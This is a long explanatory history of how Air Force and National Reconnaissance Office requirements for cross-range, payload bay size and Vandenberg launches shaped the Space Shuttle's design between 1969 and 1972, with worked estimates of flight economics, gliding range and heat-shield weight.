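# Air Force requirements in the design of the Space Shuttle

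## NASA, the Air Force and the spy satellites before the Shuttle

The Space Shuttle was a partly reusable American spacecraft that carried crews and cargo into low orbit between 1981 and 2011. NASA, the civilian space agency, designed and ran it. Between 1969 and 1972, while the design was still open, NASA accepted a set of military requirements because it needed military satellites as cargo and the military's support in Washington. The three most important requirements concerned gliding range, cargo capacity and launch sites. The Shuttle had to be able to glide 1,100 nautical miles to the left or right of its orbital track before landing, a distance that engineers call cross-range. It needed a cargo hold 15 feet across and 60 feet long, and enough lift to carry heavy satellites into orbit. It also had to fly from Vandenberg Air Force Base in California as well as from Florida. Engineers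 and historians still disagree about how much of the Shuttle's cost, complexity and accident record came from these requirements.

### The vehicle that flew

The Shuttle had three main parts: a winged orbiter, an external tank and a pair of solid-fuel boosters. The orbiter carried the crew, three main engines and cargo in its payload bay. It launched attached to the side of the external tank, which supplied the engines with liquid hydrogen and liquid oxygen and broke up in the atmosphere after every flight. The boosters, one on each side of the tank, provided most of the thrust for the first two minutes, then parachuted into the ocean, and ships towed them back for reuse. The orbiter re-entered the atmosphere belly-first, with thermal protection made of tiles and other materials to keep the heat from its structure, and glided to a runway. The dates below come mainly from Hays's chapter in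 *NASA and External Relations*, part of a NASA volume on the history of spaceflight, and from The Space Review's *A little more light in the shadows* (2026).

| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| February 1969 | President Nixon sets up a Space Task Group to plan what should follow the Apollo Moon landings |
| June 1969 | Nixon cancels the Air Force's crewed space station |
| January 1971 | NASA and the military settle the main Shuttle requirements |
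| January 1972 | Nixon approves the Shuttle |
| 1977 | *Enterprise*, a test orbiter, makes gliding and landing trials |
| April 1981 | *Columbia* makes the first orbital flight |
| January 1986 | *Challenger* breaks up during launch, killing its crew of seven |
| February 2003 | *Columbia* breaks up during re-entry, killing its crew of seven |
| July 2011 | Last flight |

### Spy satellites and the road to polar orbit

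The military chiefly wanted photographs from space. Early in 1960 an American intelligence estimate predicted that the Soviet Union would have up to 450 intercontinental missiles by mid-1963. Then the first spy satellites began to return film. Heppenheimer (1999) recounts in *The Space Shuttle Decision* that by September 1961 analysts counted only 10 to 25 Soviet launchers and expected 75 to 125 by mid-1963. The "missile gap" that had alarmed Washington was in America's favour. No other military use of space had produced a comparable result, and from then on photographic satellites had first claim on military launches.

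Such satellites work best in a polar orbit, one that passes over or near both poles. A satellite in low orbit circles the Earth in about 90 minutes. The plane of its orbit stays nearly fixed while the Earth turns about 22.5 degrees beneath it per lap, so each pass crosses a strip of ground to the west of the last one. Over several days the camera can reach any place on the globe. In the winter of 1946–47 analysts at RAND, then a research division of Douglas Aircraft that worked for the Army Air Forces, noted that a polar orbit would be ideal for scanning the oceans for ships, according to Day in *Invitation to Struggle*. The first spy satellite to return film, in August 1960, photographed eight broad north–south swaths in one mission, covering more than a fifth of the Soviet Union and Eastern Europe.

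Florida is a poor place from which to reach a polar orbit. A rocket drops its spent stages along its path, and a failed rocket may come down anywhere on it, so launch crews want open water ahead. Cape Canaveral has open water to the east, but a rocket launched due east from there enters an orbit that never goes above about 28.5 degrees north, and all of the Soviet Union lay north of 35 degrees. To reach a polar orbit directly, the rocket would have to fly north along the populated Atlantic seaboard, or south past Miami and over Cuba. From Vandenberg, on the California coast, a rocket can fly south over nothing but the Pacific. The same rocket lifts less on a polar launch than on an eastward one, however, because it gets no added speed from the Earth's rotation.

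The military made these flights on expendable rockets, which fly only once. The important ones were all derived from the Thor, Atlas and Titan ballistic missiles, and as they grew more powerful, they could carry better cameras. The Thor-Agena's modest lift limited Corona, the first series of photographic satellites, to pictures that showed details about six feet across. From 1963 the Atlas-Agena, and later the Titan III, could carry bigger telescopes, and a second series, Gambit, showed details as small as 18 inches. The Titan III-D, which could lift 30,000 pounds, launched the first HEXAGON, the largest photographic satellite of the 1970s, from Vandenberg in June 1971.

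These rockets were wasteful, since every flight destroyed one, but they suited the military because they put no crew at risk and the Air Force controlled the launch site and schedule. It could also keep both secret. A Pentagon directive of March 1962, which Hays calls the "blackout" directive, banned advance notice and press coverage of military launches. NASA bought many of the same rockets from the same contractors, but the military did not need NASA to put a satellite in orbit. The military also had a say in what NASA built, because under a 1961 agreement neither side was to start a new launcher without seeking the other's consent.

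### Dyna-Soar and the Manned Orbiting Laboratory

President Eisenhower wanted the American space programme to look peaceful, and in the summer of 1958 he gave human spaceflight to NASA, which opened that October. In doing so he turned down an Air Force plan for a first orbital flight by April 1960 and a Moon landing by December 1965. The law that created NASA still left the Defense Department in charge of activities "peculiar to or primarily associated with" weapons and military operations. The Air Force could therefore have a crewed programme of its own if it found a military job for a pilot in orbit, and it tried twice to do so.

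Dyna-Soar, short for "dynamic soaring", began in 1957. By the early 1960s it had become a small one-seat glider with a triangular wing, which a Titan III rocket would launch and a pilot would land like an aeroplane. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense from 1961, doubted that it was worth about a billion dollars. Houchin (1995) writes in *The Rise and Fall of Dyna-Soar* that McNamara wanted, for that money, a weapon system that did some mission better than an existing one. His analysts concluded that a modified Gemini, NASA's two-man capsule, might do the military work better and more cheaply. In October 1963 the President's science advisers compared Dyna-Soar with Gemini and a proposed military space station, and judged Dyna-Soar to have the least military potential. McNamara cancelled it on 10 December 1963. The Air Force had by then spent $400 million on it, almost as much as NASA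 had spent on Mercury, the project that put the first Americans in orbit.

Houchin insists that the glider could have flown and that the failure was political. Eugene Zuckert, the Secretary of the Air Force at the time, said much the same in interviews a few months later. He said that the service had oversold the idea in 1957, then reviewed and restarted it so often that Mercury overtook it. Zuckert was defending a programme he had lost, but the outline of his account fits the rest of the evidence. Dyna-Soar had to compete with NASA to fly astronauts and with robotic satellites to take photographs, and it was the more expensive choice for both. Afterwards NASA took over a growing share of the Air Force's research on hypersonic flight (faster than five times the speed of sound), which a shuttle would depend on.

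On the day he cancelled Dyna-Soar, McNamara offered the Air Force a replacement, the Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL). It was a cylinder 41 feet long and 10 feet across with a Gemini capsule at one end, and a Titan III was to launch it from Vandenberg into polar orbit for 30-day missions. Its public purpose was to find out whether people in orbit had any military use. NRO's *Index, Declassified Manned Orbiting Laboratory (MOL) Records* now states that its secret purpose was reconnaissance. Two astronauts would work a large telescope, skip cloudy regions and pick out targets. Independent historians had described this role years before Outzen (2015), in *The DORIAN Files Revealed*, published some 20,000 pages of official records on it. The Air Force chose 17 astronauts, according to SpaceNews, and several later moved to NASA, including Robert Crippen, the pilot on the first Shuttle flight to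 orbit.

No crew ever flew in MOL. Between 1965 and 1969 its projected cost doubled from $1.5 billion to $3 billion and its first crewed flight slipped from 1968 to 1972, while the Vietnam War drained the defence budget. Advisers to Richard Helms, the head of the CIA, also feared that the death of a single astronaut might ground the programme and cripple reconnaissance for a long time. (Similarly, the loss of *Challenger* in 1986 grounded the Shuttle while military satellites were waiting to fly on it.) HEXAGON, which needed no crew, began as MOL's backup, but by the late 1960s its backers argued that it made MOL unnecessary. Hays thinks this argument may have been decisive, though he could not trace its effect in open sources.

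Nixon made the decision with his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, and his budget director, Robert Mayo. Neither the Secretary of Defense, Melvin Laird, nor the Joint Chiefs of Staff knew beforehand, and Laird's appeal failed. The announcement came on 10 June 1969. The programme had spent $1.56 billion according to the NRO, or $1.4 billion according to Hays.

Heppenheimer concludes that if the Air Force still wanted to send up astronauts, it would have to work with NASA. In the summer of 1969 the only new crewed vehicle with much chance of approval was the one NASA was sketching. It is less clear how badly the Air Force still wanted to fly astronauts. Day concludes that after more than a decade of trying, it could find no cost-effective reason to put people in orbit, and Hays writes that it came to regard a large crewed presence in space as a lost cause. Some officers dreamed of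 shuttles with "USAF" on the side, while others were calling the Shuttle "the turkey" before it ever flew. The loss of MOL explains why Air Force enthusiasts for crewed flight turned to NASA, but it does not show that the service as a whole needed the Shuttle, since it already had rockets to launch its satellites.

### Who "the Air Force" was

The Space Review's *The spooks and the turkey* (2006) points out that "the Air Force", whose demands histories of the Shuttle often describe, was really three organisations. The first was the Air Force proper, which operated communications, weather and missile-warning satellites. The second was the Pentagon's office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, which oversaw advanced technology for all the services. Its head, John Foster, was the Pentagon's lead official on the Shuttle. The third was the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO),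 which ran the intelligence satellites, which were growing fast.

Eisenhower approved the creation of the NRO in August 1960, after a run of failures and press leaks had made him lose trust in the Air Force. The government did not admit that the office existed until September 1992. Its line of authority ran directly from the civilian Secretary of the Air Force to the officers in charge of each satellite project, outside the normal military chain of command. Its directors usually held an Air Force title in public. A NASA engineer in 1970 could therefore receive an "Air Force" requirement that had come from an office whose name he was not cleared to know. By 1976, NRO satellites made up 30 to 35 per cent of the military payloads assigned to the Shuttle, and their importance gave the office more influence than that share suggests.

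Day also describes a division within the Air Force between its civilian leaders and its uniformed officers. The civilians made most of the major decisions about space and then left office, while the officers had to carry out those decisions and live with the results. Day gives the Shuttle as the best example of the resentment this caused.

Too few of the three organisations' papers are available to show whether they agreed about the Shuttle in 1970 and 1971. Air Force record-keeping began to deteriorate in the mid-1960s, and even people who have searched the classified archives find much less material from after about 1966. For years the NRO would neither confirm nor deny that it held any records on the Shuttle. About a year before the last Shuttle flight, The Space Review's *Big Black and the new bird* reported on three documents from 1976, released in a State Department series, that were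 apparently the first declassified papers about the NRO's Shuttle policy.

Access to the records has improved a little since then. NRO (2026) released another 37 documents in March 2026, some of them about its mid-1970s plans for the Shuttle. Its catalogue of earlier releases lists several papers on a secret annex to the Space Task Group's 1969 report. Much of the rest is still classified.

Where documents are missing, the history depends on officials' memories. The most important witness is John McLucas, who directed the NRO from March 1969 to December 1973 and whose memoirs appeared after his death in 2002. He took part in the decisions or was close to them, but he wrote some thirty years later and discussed the Shuttle only briefly. Heppenheimer's history, the fullest on the decision to build the Shuttle, relied heavily on earlier published works for the military side. The requirements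 are well documented because NASA had to design to them, but the reasons for them are much less so. An explanation that rests on one official's memory, or on a guess about a secret satellite, therefore deserves less confidence than the record of the requirements.

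## Why NASA needed the Air Force, and what it agreed to

When Apollo 11 landed on the Moon in July 1969, NASA had approval for several more Apollo flights and for Skylab, a small space station made from Apollo hardware, but for no crewed programme after those. It needed a decision on a new launcher soon, or its astronauts would have nothing to fly once the Apollo hardware ran out. The Air Force could wait, because its existing rockets met its needs.

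### Mars, the budget and the votes in Congress

Thomas Paine, the NASA Administrator, hoped for a new programme on the scale of Apollo. He and Robert Seamans, the Secretary of the Air Force, sat on the Space Task Group, chaired by Vice President Spiro Agnew. In September 1969 the group recommended sending people to Mars before the end of the century. It offered President Nixon three programmes, which would have raised NASA's annual budget from $3.7 billion to between $5.5 billion and $9.4 billion a decade later. The plans included a large space station and a shuttle, which NASA had first thought of as the station's supply ship.

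The White House did not intend to pay for this. Heppenheimer recounts that John Ehrlichman, one of Nixon's closest advisers, told Agnew before the report came out that there was no money for Mars. In an internal paper, Bureau of the Budget staff advised against endorsing Mars, the station or the Shuttle. They also worked out that on $1.5 billion a year, NASA could still send robotic probes to the planets but would stop all crewed flight in July 1970.

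Paine asked for $4.5 billion for the 1971 budget year. Nixon first allowed $3.7 billion, then cut that twice in January 1970, to $3.33 billion, and Congress appropriated $3.27 billion. This was NASA's fourth budget cut in a row. Employment at the agency and its contractors had approached 400,000 in 1966, and Paine expected it to fall from 190,000 to 140,000 during 1971. He stopped production of the Saturn V Moon rocket and cancelled two Moon landings. Without new Saturns, NASA had no sure way to launch a large one-piece station, and in mid-1970 Dale Myers, who ran its crewed programmes, decided to go ahead with the Shuttle first. From then on, NASA's plans for human spaceflight depended on one vehicle, which Nixon had not yet approved.

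NASA also nearly lost the money to design the Shuttle. The administration's budget for 1971 included $110 million for work on the Shuttle and the space station, which NASA presented as one programme. Olin Teague, one of NASA's strongest allies in the House of Representatives, said in 1970 that the space programme was "the easiest thing on earth to vote against". That April Joseph Karth, a Minnesota Democrat, proposed an amendment to remove all the Shuttle and station money. He called the programme a "back door" to a Mars expedition that would cost $50 billion to $100 billion. The House voted 53 to 53, and the amendment failed because House rules treat a tie as a defeat.

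In the Senate, Walter Mondale, another Minnesota Democrat, tried to do the same at least five times in three years. He asked how the country could begin such a project while many of its citizens were malnourished and its rivers were polluted.

| Vote on Mondale's amendment | For removing the money | Against | Share for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| May 1970 | 29 | 56 | 34% |
| July 1970 | 28 | 32 | 47% |
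| December 1970 | 26 | 50 | 34% |
| 1971 | 22 | 64 | 26% |
| 1972 | 21 | 61 | 26% |

In July 1970 the Senate was debating a bill that funded housing and cities as well as space, so senators could move money between them. Paine and Hugh Scott, the Republican leader, arranged for Senator Barry Goldwater to propose a small increase for NASA. They expected it to lose, but hoped that senators who had voted against space once would feel freer to oppose the serious cuts that came next. The amendment lost 15 to 58, and two proposed cuts then failed by five votes each.

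Senate opposition probably faded more gradually than Heppenheimer suggests. He takes the December vote as proof that it had collapsed, and he credits NASA's efforts to win Air Force support and its postponement of the station. But Mondale won a third of the votes in both May and December, and July was the exception. His share dropped to a quarter only in 1971, when the Air Force publicly endorsed the Shuttle. Military support may well have helped, since a vehicle that launched spy satellites was hard to describe as a disguised first step to Mars. But by then NASA had also put off the station, and some senators had tired of the question. John Pastore, who chaired the Senate Appropriations Committee and had switched to NASA's side, said in December that both houses had already decided the matter.

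### Why the Shuttle needed every payload

NASA could no longer sell the Shuttle as a step towards something grander, so it had to argue that the vehicle would save money. A reusable launcher costs more to develop than an expendable one but should cost less each time it flies. Suppose that each Shuttle flight replaces one expendable rocket. If D is the cost of developing the Shuttle, E the cost of launching the expendable rocket and S the cost of a Shuttle flight, then the savings cover the development cost after N flights, where

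N = D / (E − S)

Every payload that stays on an expendable rocket removes one saving of E − S and leaves D as large as before.

The Budget Bureau's staff had compared the Shuttle with an improved Titan III in August 1969 and concluded that the Titan would be cheaper even at 55 flights a year, and by a wider margin at lower rates. This was partly because they valued a future dollar less than a present one, since money in hand can earn interest. At a rate of 10 per cent, for example, $100 saved ten years from now is worth about $39 today. The Shuttle's development costs would come first and its savings years later, so this method weighed heavily against it. The staff also doubted that the Pentagon would give up its rockets even if the Shuttle worked, citing "strong vested interests" in the existing boosters and launch sites.

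NASA responded by offering to use the Shuttle for all launches of its own spacecraft, commercial satellites, and military and intelligence satellites. According to NASA's *The Flight of STS-1*, a history of the first orbital mission, the agency said that the Shuttle could fly 736 times between 1978 and 1990, or about 57 times a year. A more cautious forecast was 566 flights over the same 13 years, or about 44 a year. Mathematica, a private company that NASA had hired, calculated that the Shuttle would earn back its development cost at the lower rate. Klaus Heiss and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist best known as a founder of game theory, led the study. Their contract was dated June 1970, and their report, *Economic Analysis of the Space Shuttle System*, is dated 31 January 1972, a few weeks after Nixon approved the Shuttle.

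In the early 1970s, analysts expected military and intelligence satellites to make up 35 per cent of future launches. When Nixon approved the Shuttle, NASA promised to develop it for a little over $5 billion. The table below rounds this to $5 billion and divides it by different numbers of flights to give an idea of what the military and intelligence launches were worth to NASA.

| Flights over 13 years | Number | Development cost per flight |
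| --- | --- | --- |
| NASA's higher forecast | 736 | $6.8 million |
| The cautious forecast | 566 | $8.8 million |
| The cautious forecast without the 35% that were military | 368 | $13.6 million |
| Eight flights a year | 104 | $48.1 million |

The last column also shows how much each flight must save, compared with an expendable rocket, for the programme to break even before interest. Without the military flights, the required saving rises from $8.8 million to $13.6 million, an increase of 54 per cent. The percentage would be the same for any development cost, because it depends only on the share of flights lost.

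NASA's dependence on military flights may have been greater. David (2015), in *NASA's Secret Relationships*, puts the Defense Department's initial plans at about 20 Shuttle missions a year from 1978 to 1990, or 260 in all. These would make up 35 per cent of the flights in the higher forecast and 46 per cent of the 566 in the cautious one. Without them, each of the remaining 306 flights in the cautious forecast would have to save $16.3 million.

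These calculations are crude because they treat every flight as equally valuable and accept NASA's forecasts, which few historians now do. Dwayne Day writes in The Space Review that the forecasts rested on many illogical assumptions, including a very large number of missions for Spacelab, a laboratory that fitted inside the payload bay. According to the same NASA history, even the cautious figure was a great overestimate, and around 2000 the Shuttle was flying six to eight times a year. The last row of the table shows how that rate would have affected the original argument.

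Officials were still relying on such forecasts after Nixon's decision. In March 1972 NASA claimed that the Shuttle would cost about $5.2 billion less than expendable launchers. GAO, the auditing office of Congress, reviewed that claim in 1973, along with a list of missions totaling 581 flights. All of these forecasts assumed that the military would move its satellites to the Shuttle. NASA needed the Pentagon to say publicly that it would, to answer the Budget Bureau's doubts.

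### Two years of bargaining

The formal talks began in 1969, when Paine and Seamans set up a joint study to find a shuttle design that would suit both agencies. Seamans had been NASA's deputy administrator in the 1960s. On the Space Task Group, he had opposed the station and accepted the Shuttle only with misgivings. George Mueller, who then ran NASA's crewed programmes, and Grant Hansen, the Air Force's assistant secretary for research and development, co-chaired the study. They produced a secret three-volume report in June 1969.

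In the same month, NASA wrote down the characteristics it wanted, including a cross-range of only 250 to 400 nautical miles, enough to give an orbiter at least one chance to return to Cape Canaveral every 24 hours. The Air Force wanted 1,100 nautical miles, so that a shuttle launched from Vandenberg could land there after one orbit.

Mueller also met Air Force representatives informally, and repeatedly, during 1969 at his home in Georgetown, Washington. His guests included Hansen and Michael Yarymovych, an Air Force deputy assistant secretary, whose later account of the talks has shaped most histories of the Shuttle. Yarymovych said he promised Mueller the Air Force's support if NASA provided the large payload bay and the ability to return to Vandenberg after one orbit. He said Mueller knew this meant replacing the straight wing that NASA's designers preferred with a triangular one, "but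 he had no choice. He agreed." Mueller left NASA in December 1969.

In January 1970 Paine wrote to Seamans about a payload bay 15 feet across and 60 feet long, and the two men did not disagree about its size. In February they replaced the temporary study with a permanent body, the Space Transportation System Committee. Each agency supplied half the members, and Myers and Hansen were the chairmen. Under the founding agreement, NASA would manage the Shuttle's development and the work would be generally unclassified.

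The committee, in Heppenheimer's phrase, "agreed to disagree" on cross-range. NASA was about to pay two teams of contractors $8 million each for detailed design studies. Each team was to design two orbiters, one able to glide 200 nautical miles to the side and the other 1,500. The shorter range suited a straight wing, and the longer one was well beyond what the Air Force needed. The board that chose the contractors included Air Force members, and in May 1970 it picked teams led by McDonnell Douglas and North American Rockwell.

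Hansen said that spring, "We don't consider the Shuttle important enough to set money aside for it," and added that expendable rockets could do the Air Force's work for another ten years. As a negotiator, he had reason to say this even if he didn't believe it, but the Air Force did not put up the money, which suggests that he meant it.

At a committee meeting in June 1970, Air Force officers presented classified figures on their present and future satellites and asked that the shuttle be able to carry 40,000 pounds to polar orbit. NASA replied in October that the orbiter could do this if it landed as a glider, without the jet engines its designers had planned for landing. By then NASA was accepting the military's figures on most matters, though some of its engineers still resisted. Max Faget, who had designed the Mercury capsule and headed engineering at NASA's centre in Houston, suggested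 late in 1970 that the agency try for a narrower payload bay. Within three days, Major Patrick Crotty of the Air Force replied that his service would not change its position.

Heppenheimer tells this story, in which a major overrules one of NASA's most powerful engineers, to show how far power had shifted from NASA to the Air Force. But Crotty's authority came from a requirement that Paine had discussed with Seamans almost a year earlier and that NASA had since written into its instructions to contractors. Faget's own superiors had already settled the point he was trying to reopen.

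Cross-range was still undecided when NASA met the study contractors and the Air Force in Williamsburg, Virginia, on 19 and 20 January 1971 to fix the requirements for the rest of the design work. NASA adopted the triangular wing and the full 1,100 nautical miles of cross-range. It also confirmed that the shuttle would have to lift 40,000 pounds to polar orbit, equivalent to 65,000 pounds on an eastward launch from Florida. According to Heppenheimer, NASA gave the Air Force everything it wanted.

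NASA received its public endorsement ten weeks later. On 30 March Seamans told the Senate space committee that the Air Force would strongly recommend that Congress authorise the Shuttle if the studies under way confirmed its promise, as he thought they would. Once the Shuttle was in service, the Defense Department expected to launch "essentially all" its payloads on it and to phase out its expendable rockets, except perhaps very small ones such as the Scout.

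The Budget Bureau's staff had doubted the Pentagon would make this promise, and Seamans had hedged it. He also testified to Congress that he could not call the Shuttle "an essential military requirement". The NASA history describes the Air Force's backing as support by default, because the service risked none of its own money and would benefit if the vehicle worked.

### Who paid, and who could still walk away

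The Air Force paid nothing towards developing the Shuttle or building the orbiters. Heppenheimer notes that it would still get the equivalent of one or more orbiters for its own use, free. In return it agreed to pay for its own launch site at Vandenberg. David adds a second large Air Force expense, the Inertial Upper Stage, a rocket that would carry satellites from the Shuttle's low orbit to higher ones. The military needed both for its own missions, and neither reduced the money NASA needed for the vehicle itself.

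The Air Force contributed some technology. Since 1967 it had been paying Pratt & Whitney to develop an advanced hydrogen-fuelled engine, the XLR-129. It handed the project to NASA in 1970, and Air Force engineers shared what they had learned with the other two companies studying engines for the Shuttle. Air Force leaders also suggested they might provide money. McLucas, then director of the NRO, recalled that he was willing to provide "some relatively modest funding" but not to become a major backer, according to The Space Review. Seamans told the Senate that military spending on the Shuttle would be small for two or three years, but that equipping a Defense Department fleet would later take major funds. The department never bought that fleet, and in the late 1970s it was still refusing to pay for orbiters. In 1980, with the first orbital flight badly delayed, the department's civilian leaders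 agreed to cover extra costs out of the Air Force's budget.

NASA agreed to do much more. It would build and pay for a bigger, heavier vehicle than it wanted for its own missions, with more thermal protection. David calls this the only time in NASA's history that defence and intelligence requirements determined the size and capacity of a spacecraft. In exchange, NASA kept control of the programme, won a powerful ally in Congress and could count the military's satellites in its forecasts.

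The timing also favoured the Air Force. NASA had to meet its obligations first, by settling the wing design, payload bay size and lifting capacity in the early 1970s. The Air Force's main obligation, to move its satellites to the Shuttle, would begin only once the Shuttle was flying, and David notes that it applied only if the vehicle proved reliable and economical. If it did not, the Air Force could keep using its rockets, but NASA could no longer switch to a smaller orbiter.

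### Did NASA have a choice?

The documents show a slower process than the one Yarymovych describes. He claims that Mueller "had no choice" and had to make a single bargain in 1969, trading the payload bay and the cross-range for Air Force support. But the cross-range remained undecided for a year after Mueller left, while the Air Force went on working with NASA. Heppenheimer, who quotes Yarymovych, also warns that no conversation in Mueller's living room could have settled the matter. Perhaps Mueller did agree in private and his successors treated the question as open, in which case his agreement did not bind NASA.

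NASA was still testing how firm the terms were after Williamsburg. In June 1971 Myers asked Hansen what would happen if NASA built a smaller bay. Hansen answered that NASA could do so, but that the military would then keep some of its Titans and find the Shuttle much less attractive. He did not threaten to campaign against the programme, but leaving many satellites on Titans would have reduced the number of forecast Shuttle flights, on which NASA's economic case rested.

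The claim therefore holds only for a shuttle meant to replace the nation's rockets. NASA could have proposed a small craft to carry crews and left satellites to expendable rockets. According to the NASA history, Dale Reed, an engineer at NASA's flight research centre in California, later argued that by 1971 the technology existed to put a low-cost reusable glider on top of a Titan III. Such a vehicle would have needed no military cargo, but NASA could not have claimed that it would replace other rockets and save billions. NASA would have had to defend it as a way of keeping astronauts in space, an argument the Budget Bureau's staff had already dismissed in 1969. They wrote that no crewed project could match the return of robotic ones for the same cost. In May 1971 their successors at the Office of Management and Budget proposed a limit on NASA's spending. NASA's leaders chose to justify the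 Shuttle by its savings, and after that they could hardly refuse the Air Force, which might supply a third or more of the Shuttle's flights.

It is less certain how hard the Air Force would have pushed, and the usual account rests on thin evidence. Day complained in The Space Review in 2006 that historians knew little beyond the outline of the deal, and that Heppenheimer had taken even that largely from secondary sources. *The Flight of STS-1* cites Heppenheimer for NASA's motives, so it cannot confirm him on that point. Heppenheimer took Yarymovych's words from Jerry Grey's book *Enterprise*. Sources also differ on whom Yarymovych worked for. Heppenheimer places him in the Air Force, while Day describes him in the late 1960s as a NASA employee on assignment to the Pentagon's research office. He may have held both posts in turn, but it matters whether he was setting the Air Force's terms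 or passing them on.

Day does not dispute that NASA made the concessions, but he asks who on the military side demanded them and what they promised in return. The best document he found is the joint committee's report of June 1971, which lists the requirements and briefly gives reasons for them. He thinks the requirements that reached NASA through that committee were really the NRO's. In 2022 The Space Review drew on newly released NRO papers and part of an official history, but these mainly cover 1972 to 1981, after the bargain was made.

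Seamans had told the Senate to expect nearly all military payloads on the Shuttle. But McLucas, who headed the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which owned the largest of those payloads, wrote in his memoirs that he never intended the Shuttle to become the only way to launch major satellites. If his memory is accurate, NASA redesigned the orbiter in exchange for a promise that he did not fully support.

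## The cross-range requirement

The Air Force's figure of 1,100 nautical miles follows from the rotation of the Earth. A shuttle that took off due south from Vandenberg would fly over both poles and come back to the base's latitude about 90 minutes later. In that time the Earth would have turned 22.5 degrees and carried the base eastward. A degree of longitude is 60 nautical miles wide at the equator and narrows with the cosine of the latitude. Vandenberg lies at about 34.7 degrees north, so the base would have moved

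60 × cos 34.7° × 22.5 ≈ 1,110 nautical miles

Cross-range is the shortest distance from the orbital track to the runway, which on a round Earth is slightly less than the distance along the line of latitude. If d is the cross-range as an angle, then sin d = cos 34.7° × sin 22.5°, which makes d about 18.3 degrees, or 1,100 nautical miles.

The match is so close that planners almost certainly got the number from a one-orbit flight out of Vandenberg and back. Hallion (1983), in *The Path to the Space Shuttle*, an official Air Force monograph, reports that the service first asked for 1,500 nautical miles and later settled for 1,100. Heppenheimer treats the larger figure as a design exercise meant to make the real requirement look easier. A one-orbit return would not have needed 1,500 nautical miles from any launch site, since even at the equator the ground moves only 1,350 nautical miles in 90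 minutes.

NASA needed less cross-range because it would accept a longer wait before landing. It planned to supply a space station in an orbit tilted 55 degrees to the equator, where successive northbound tracks pass Florida roughly 900 nautical miles apart, as do successive southbound tracks. With a cross-range of 300 nautical miles, an orbiter could reach Cape Canaveral from about one pass a day, which fits the 250 to 400 nautical miles that NASA had asked for. Max Faget's straight-wing orbiter had a cross-range of 230. Heppenheimer writes that simple modifications would have closed that gap, but they could not have raised the cross-range to the Air Force's 1,100.

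### How a glider gains sideways distance

A returning spacecraft moves sideways by banking. Its wings or body produce lift, and when it rolls to one side, part of that lift holds it up and the rest pulls it into a turn. How far sideways it can go depends mainly on its lift-to-drag ratio (L/D) at hypersonic speed, because lift turns the craft and drag shortens the flight by slowing it down.

Engineers make a first estimate by assuming an equilibrium glide, in which the vehicle sinks so gently that the upward part of its lift always balances its remaining weight:

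lift × cos b = m × (g − V²/R)

Here b is the bank angle, m the mass, g the acceleration of gravity, V the speed and R the radius of the Earth. At orbital speed V²/R equals g, so the vehicle needs no lift to stay up. It needs more and more as it slows. Doubling L/D halves the drag that comes with a given amount of lift, so the vehicle takes twice as long to slow down and covers twice the distance. It also turns through twice the angle on the way. The sideways distance therefore grows with the square of L/D. Adding up the whole glide, from orbital speed to a stop at a bank angle of 45 degrees, gives

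cross-range ≈ (π²/48) × R × (L/D)² ≈ 707 × (L/D)² nautical miles

The table applies this to two capsules, with L/D values from Hallion, and to the two kinds of orbiter in a NASA comparison that Heppenheimer reproduces.

| Vehicle | Hypersonic L/D | Estimated cross-range (nautical miles) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini capsule | 0.25 | 44 |
| Apollo capsule, highest L/D it needed in flight | 0.31 | 68 |
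| Straight-wing orbiter | 0.5 | 177 |
| Delta-wing orbiter | 1.7 | 2,040 |

The last figure is too high because the formula assumes a slight turn and a flat Earth. These assumptions introduce little error for a capsule, but much more for a vehicle that ends up flying at right angles to its original path. Calculating the same glide step by step over a round Earth gives the delta-wing orbiter a cross-range of about 1,400 nautical miles, and shows that a vehicle needs an L/D of about 1.4 to cover 1,100. These estimates assume an ideal glide, and a real orbiter would lose some of that distance to keep its skin cool. The gap between the two designs is still large. Even with a 50 percent higher L/D, Faget's orbiter would have covered less than 400 nautical miles.

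### The heat and the weight

Faget planned to avoid most of the heat of re-entry by having his orbiter re-enter like a capsule, with its nose very high and its broad underside facing forward, producing high drag and little lift. A blunt shape pushes a strong shock wave ahead of it, and most of the energy the vehicle loses heats the air there. This kind of re-entry is also short, whereas with airplane-style re-entry, he said, "you are stuck in the atmosphere, going fast for a long time."

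To glide further and gain cross-range, the pilot had to lower the nose, which increased lift and reduced drag. Heppenheimer writes that this raised both the rate of heating and its duration, and he calls the result a "double dose" of extra thermal protection. The rate of heating determines how hot the surface becomes and therefore which materials can survive there. The silica tiles that NASA and Lockheed were developing could withstand 2,500 degrees Fahrenheit and radiated most of the heat away, but some of it slowly soaked inwards, so longer heating required thicker insulation to protect the structure underneath. A delta wing, a triangular wing that runs along much of the fuselage, also had more surface to cover than a straight one.

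The best figures for the weight come from a study by the aircraft company Lockheed for NASA, summarized in *Integral Launch and Reentry Vehicle* (1969). The study describes a wingless orbiter with a triangular body. Its shape allowed a cross-range of 1,500 nautical miles, but its designers gave it a heat shield sufficient for only 400, which saved 8,000 to 10,000 pounds. The orbiter weighed 183,830 pounds without propellant or payload, including about 35,300 pounds of "environmental protection", the category that included the heat shield. A shield for the full 1,500 nautical miles would have made the orbiter about 5 per cent heavier and its environmental protection about a quarter heavier.

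The extra five per cent came out of the payload. Lockheed calculated that every pound added to the orbiter removed a pound of payload, because the orbiter went all the way to orbit, while a pound added to the booster, which turned back early, removed only about 0.15 pounds. The heavier shield would therefore have used up 16 to 20 per cent of a 50,000-pound payload. Lockheed also estimated that a new kind of heat shield could gain up to 35 per cent in weight during development, which would raise the loss to as much as 13,500 pounds.

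The first volume of Lockheed's full report, *Integral Launch and Reentry Vehicle*, estimates that a vehicle with 1,500 nautical miles of cross-range would carry at most 10,000 pounds less payload than one with none. If both estimates are right, almost all of that loss comes from the cross-range beyond 400 nautical miles, which NASA had not asked for.

Lockheed had a reason to understate the weight that a long gliding range would add, because that range was the main attraction of the shape it was promoting. Its figures are also for an orbiter from a fully reusable design that nobody built. The Air Force wanted 1,100 nautical miles, not 1,500, which would have reduced the weight penalty. But Lockheed compared two heat shields on the same body, so its figures leave out any weight that NASA added by changing from a straight wing to a delta.

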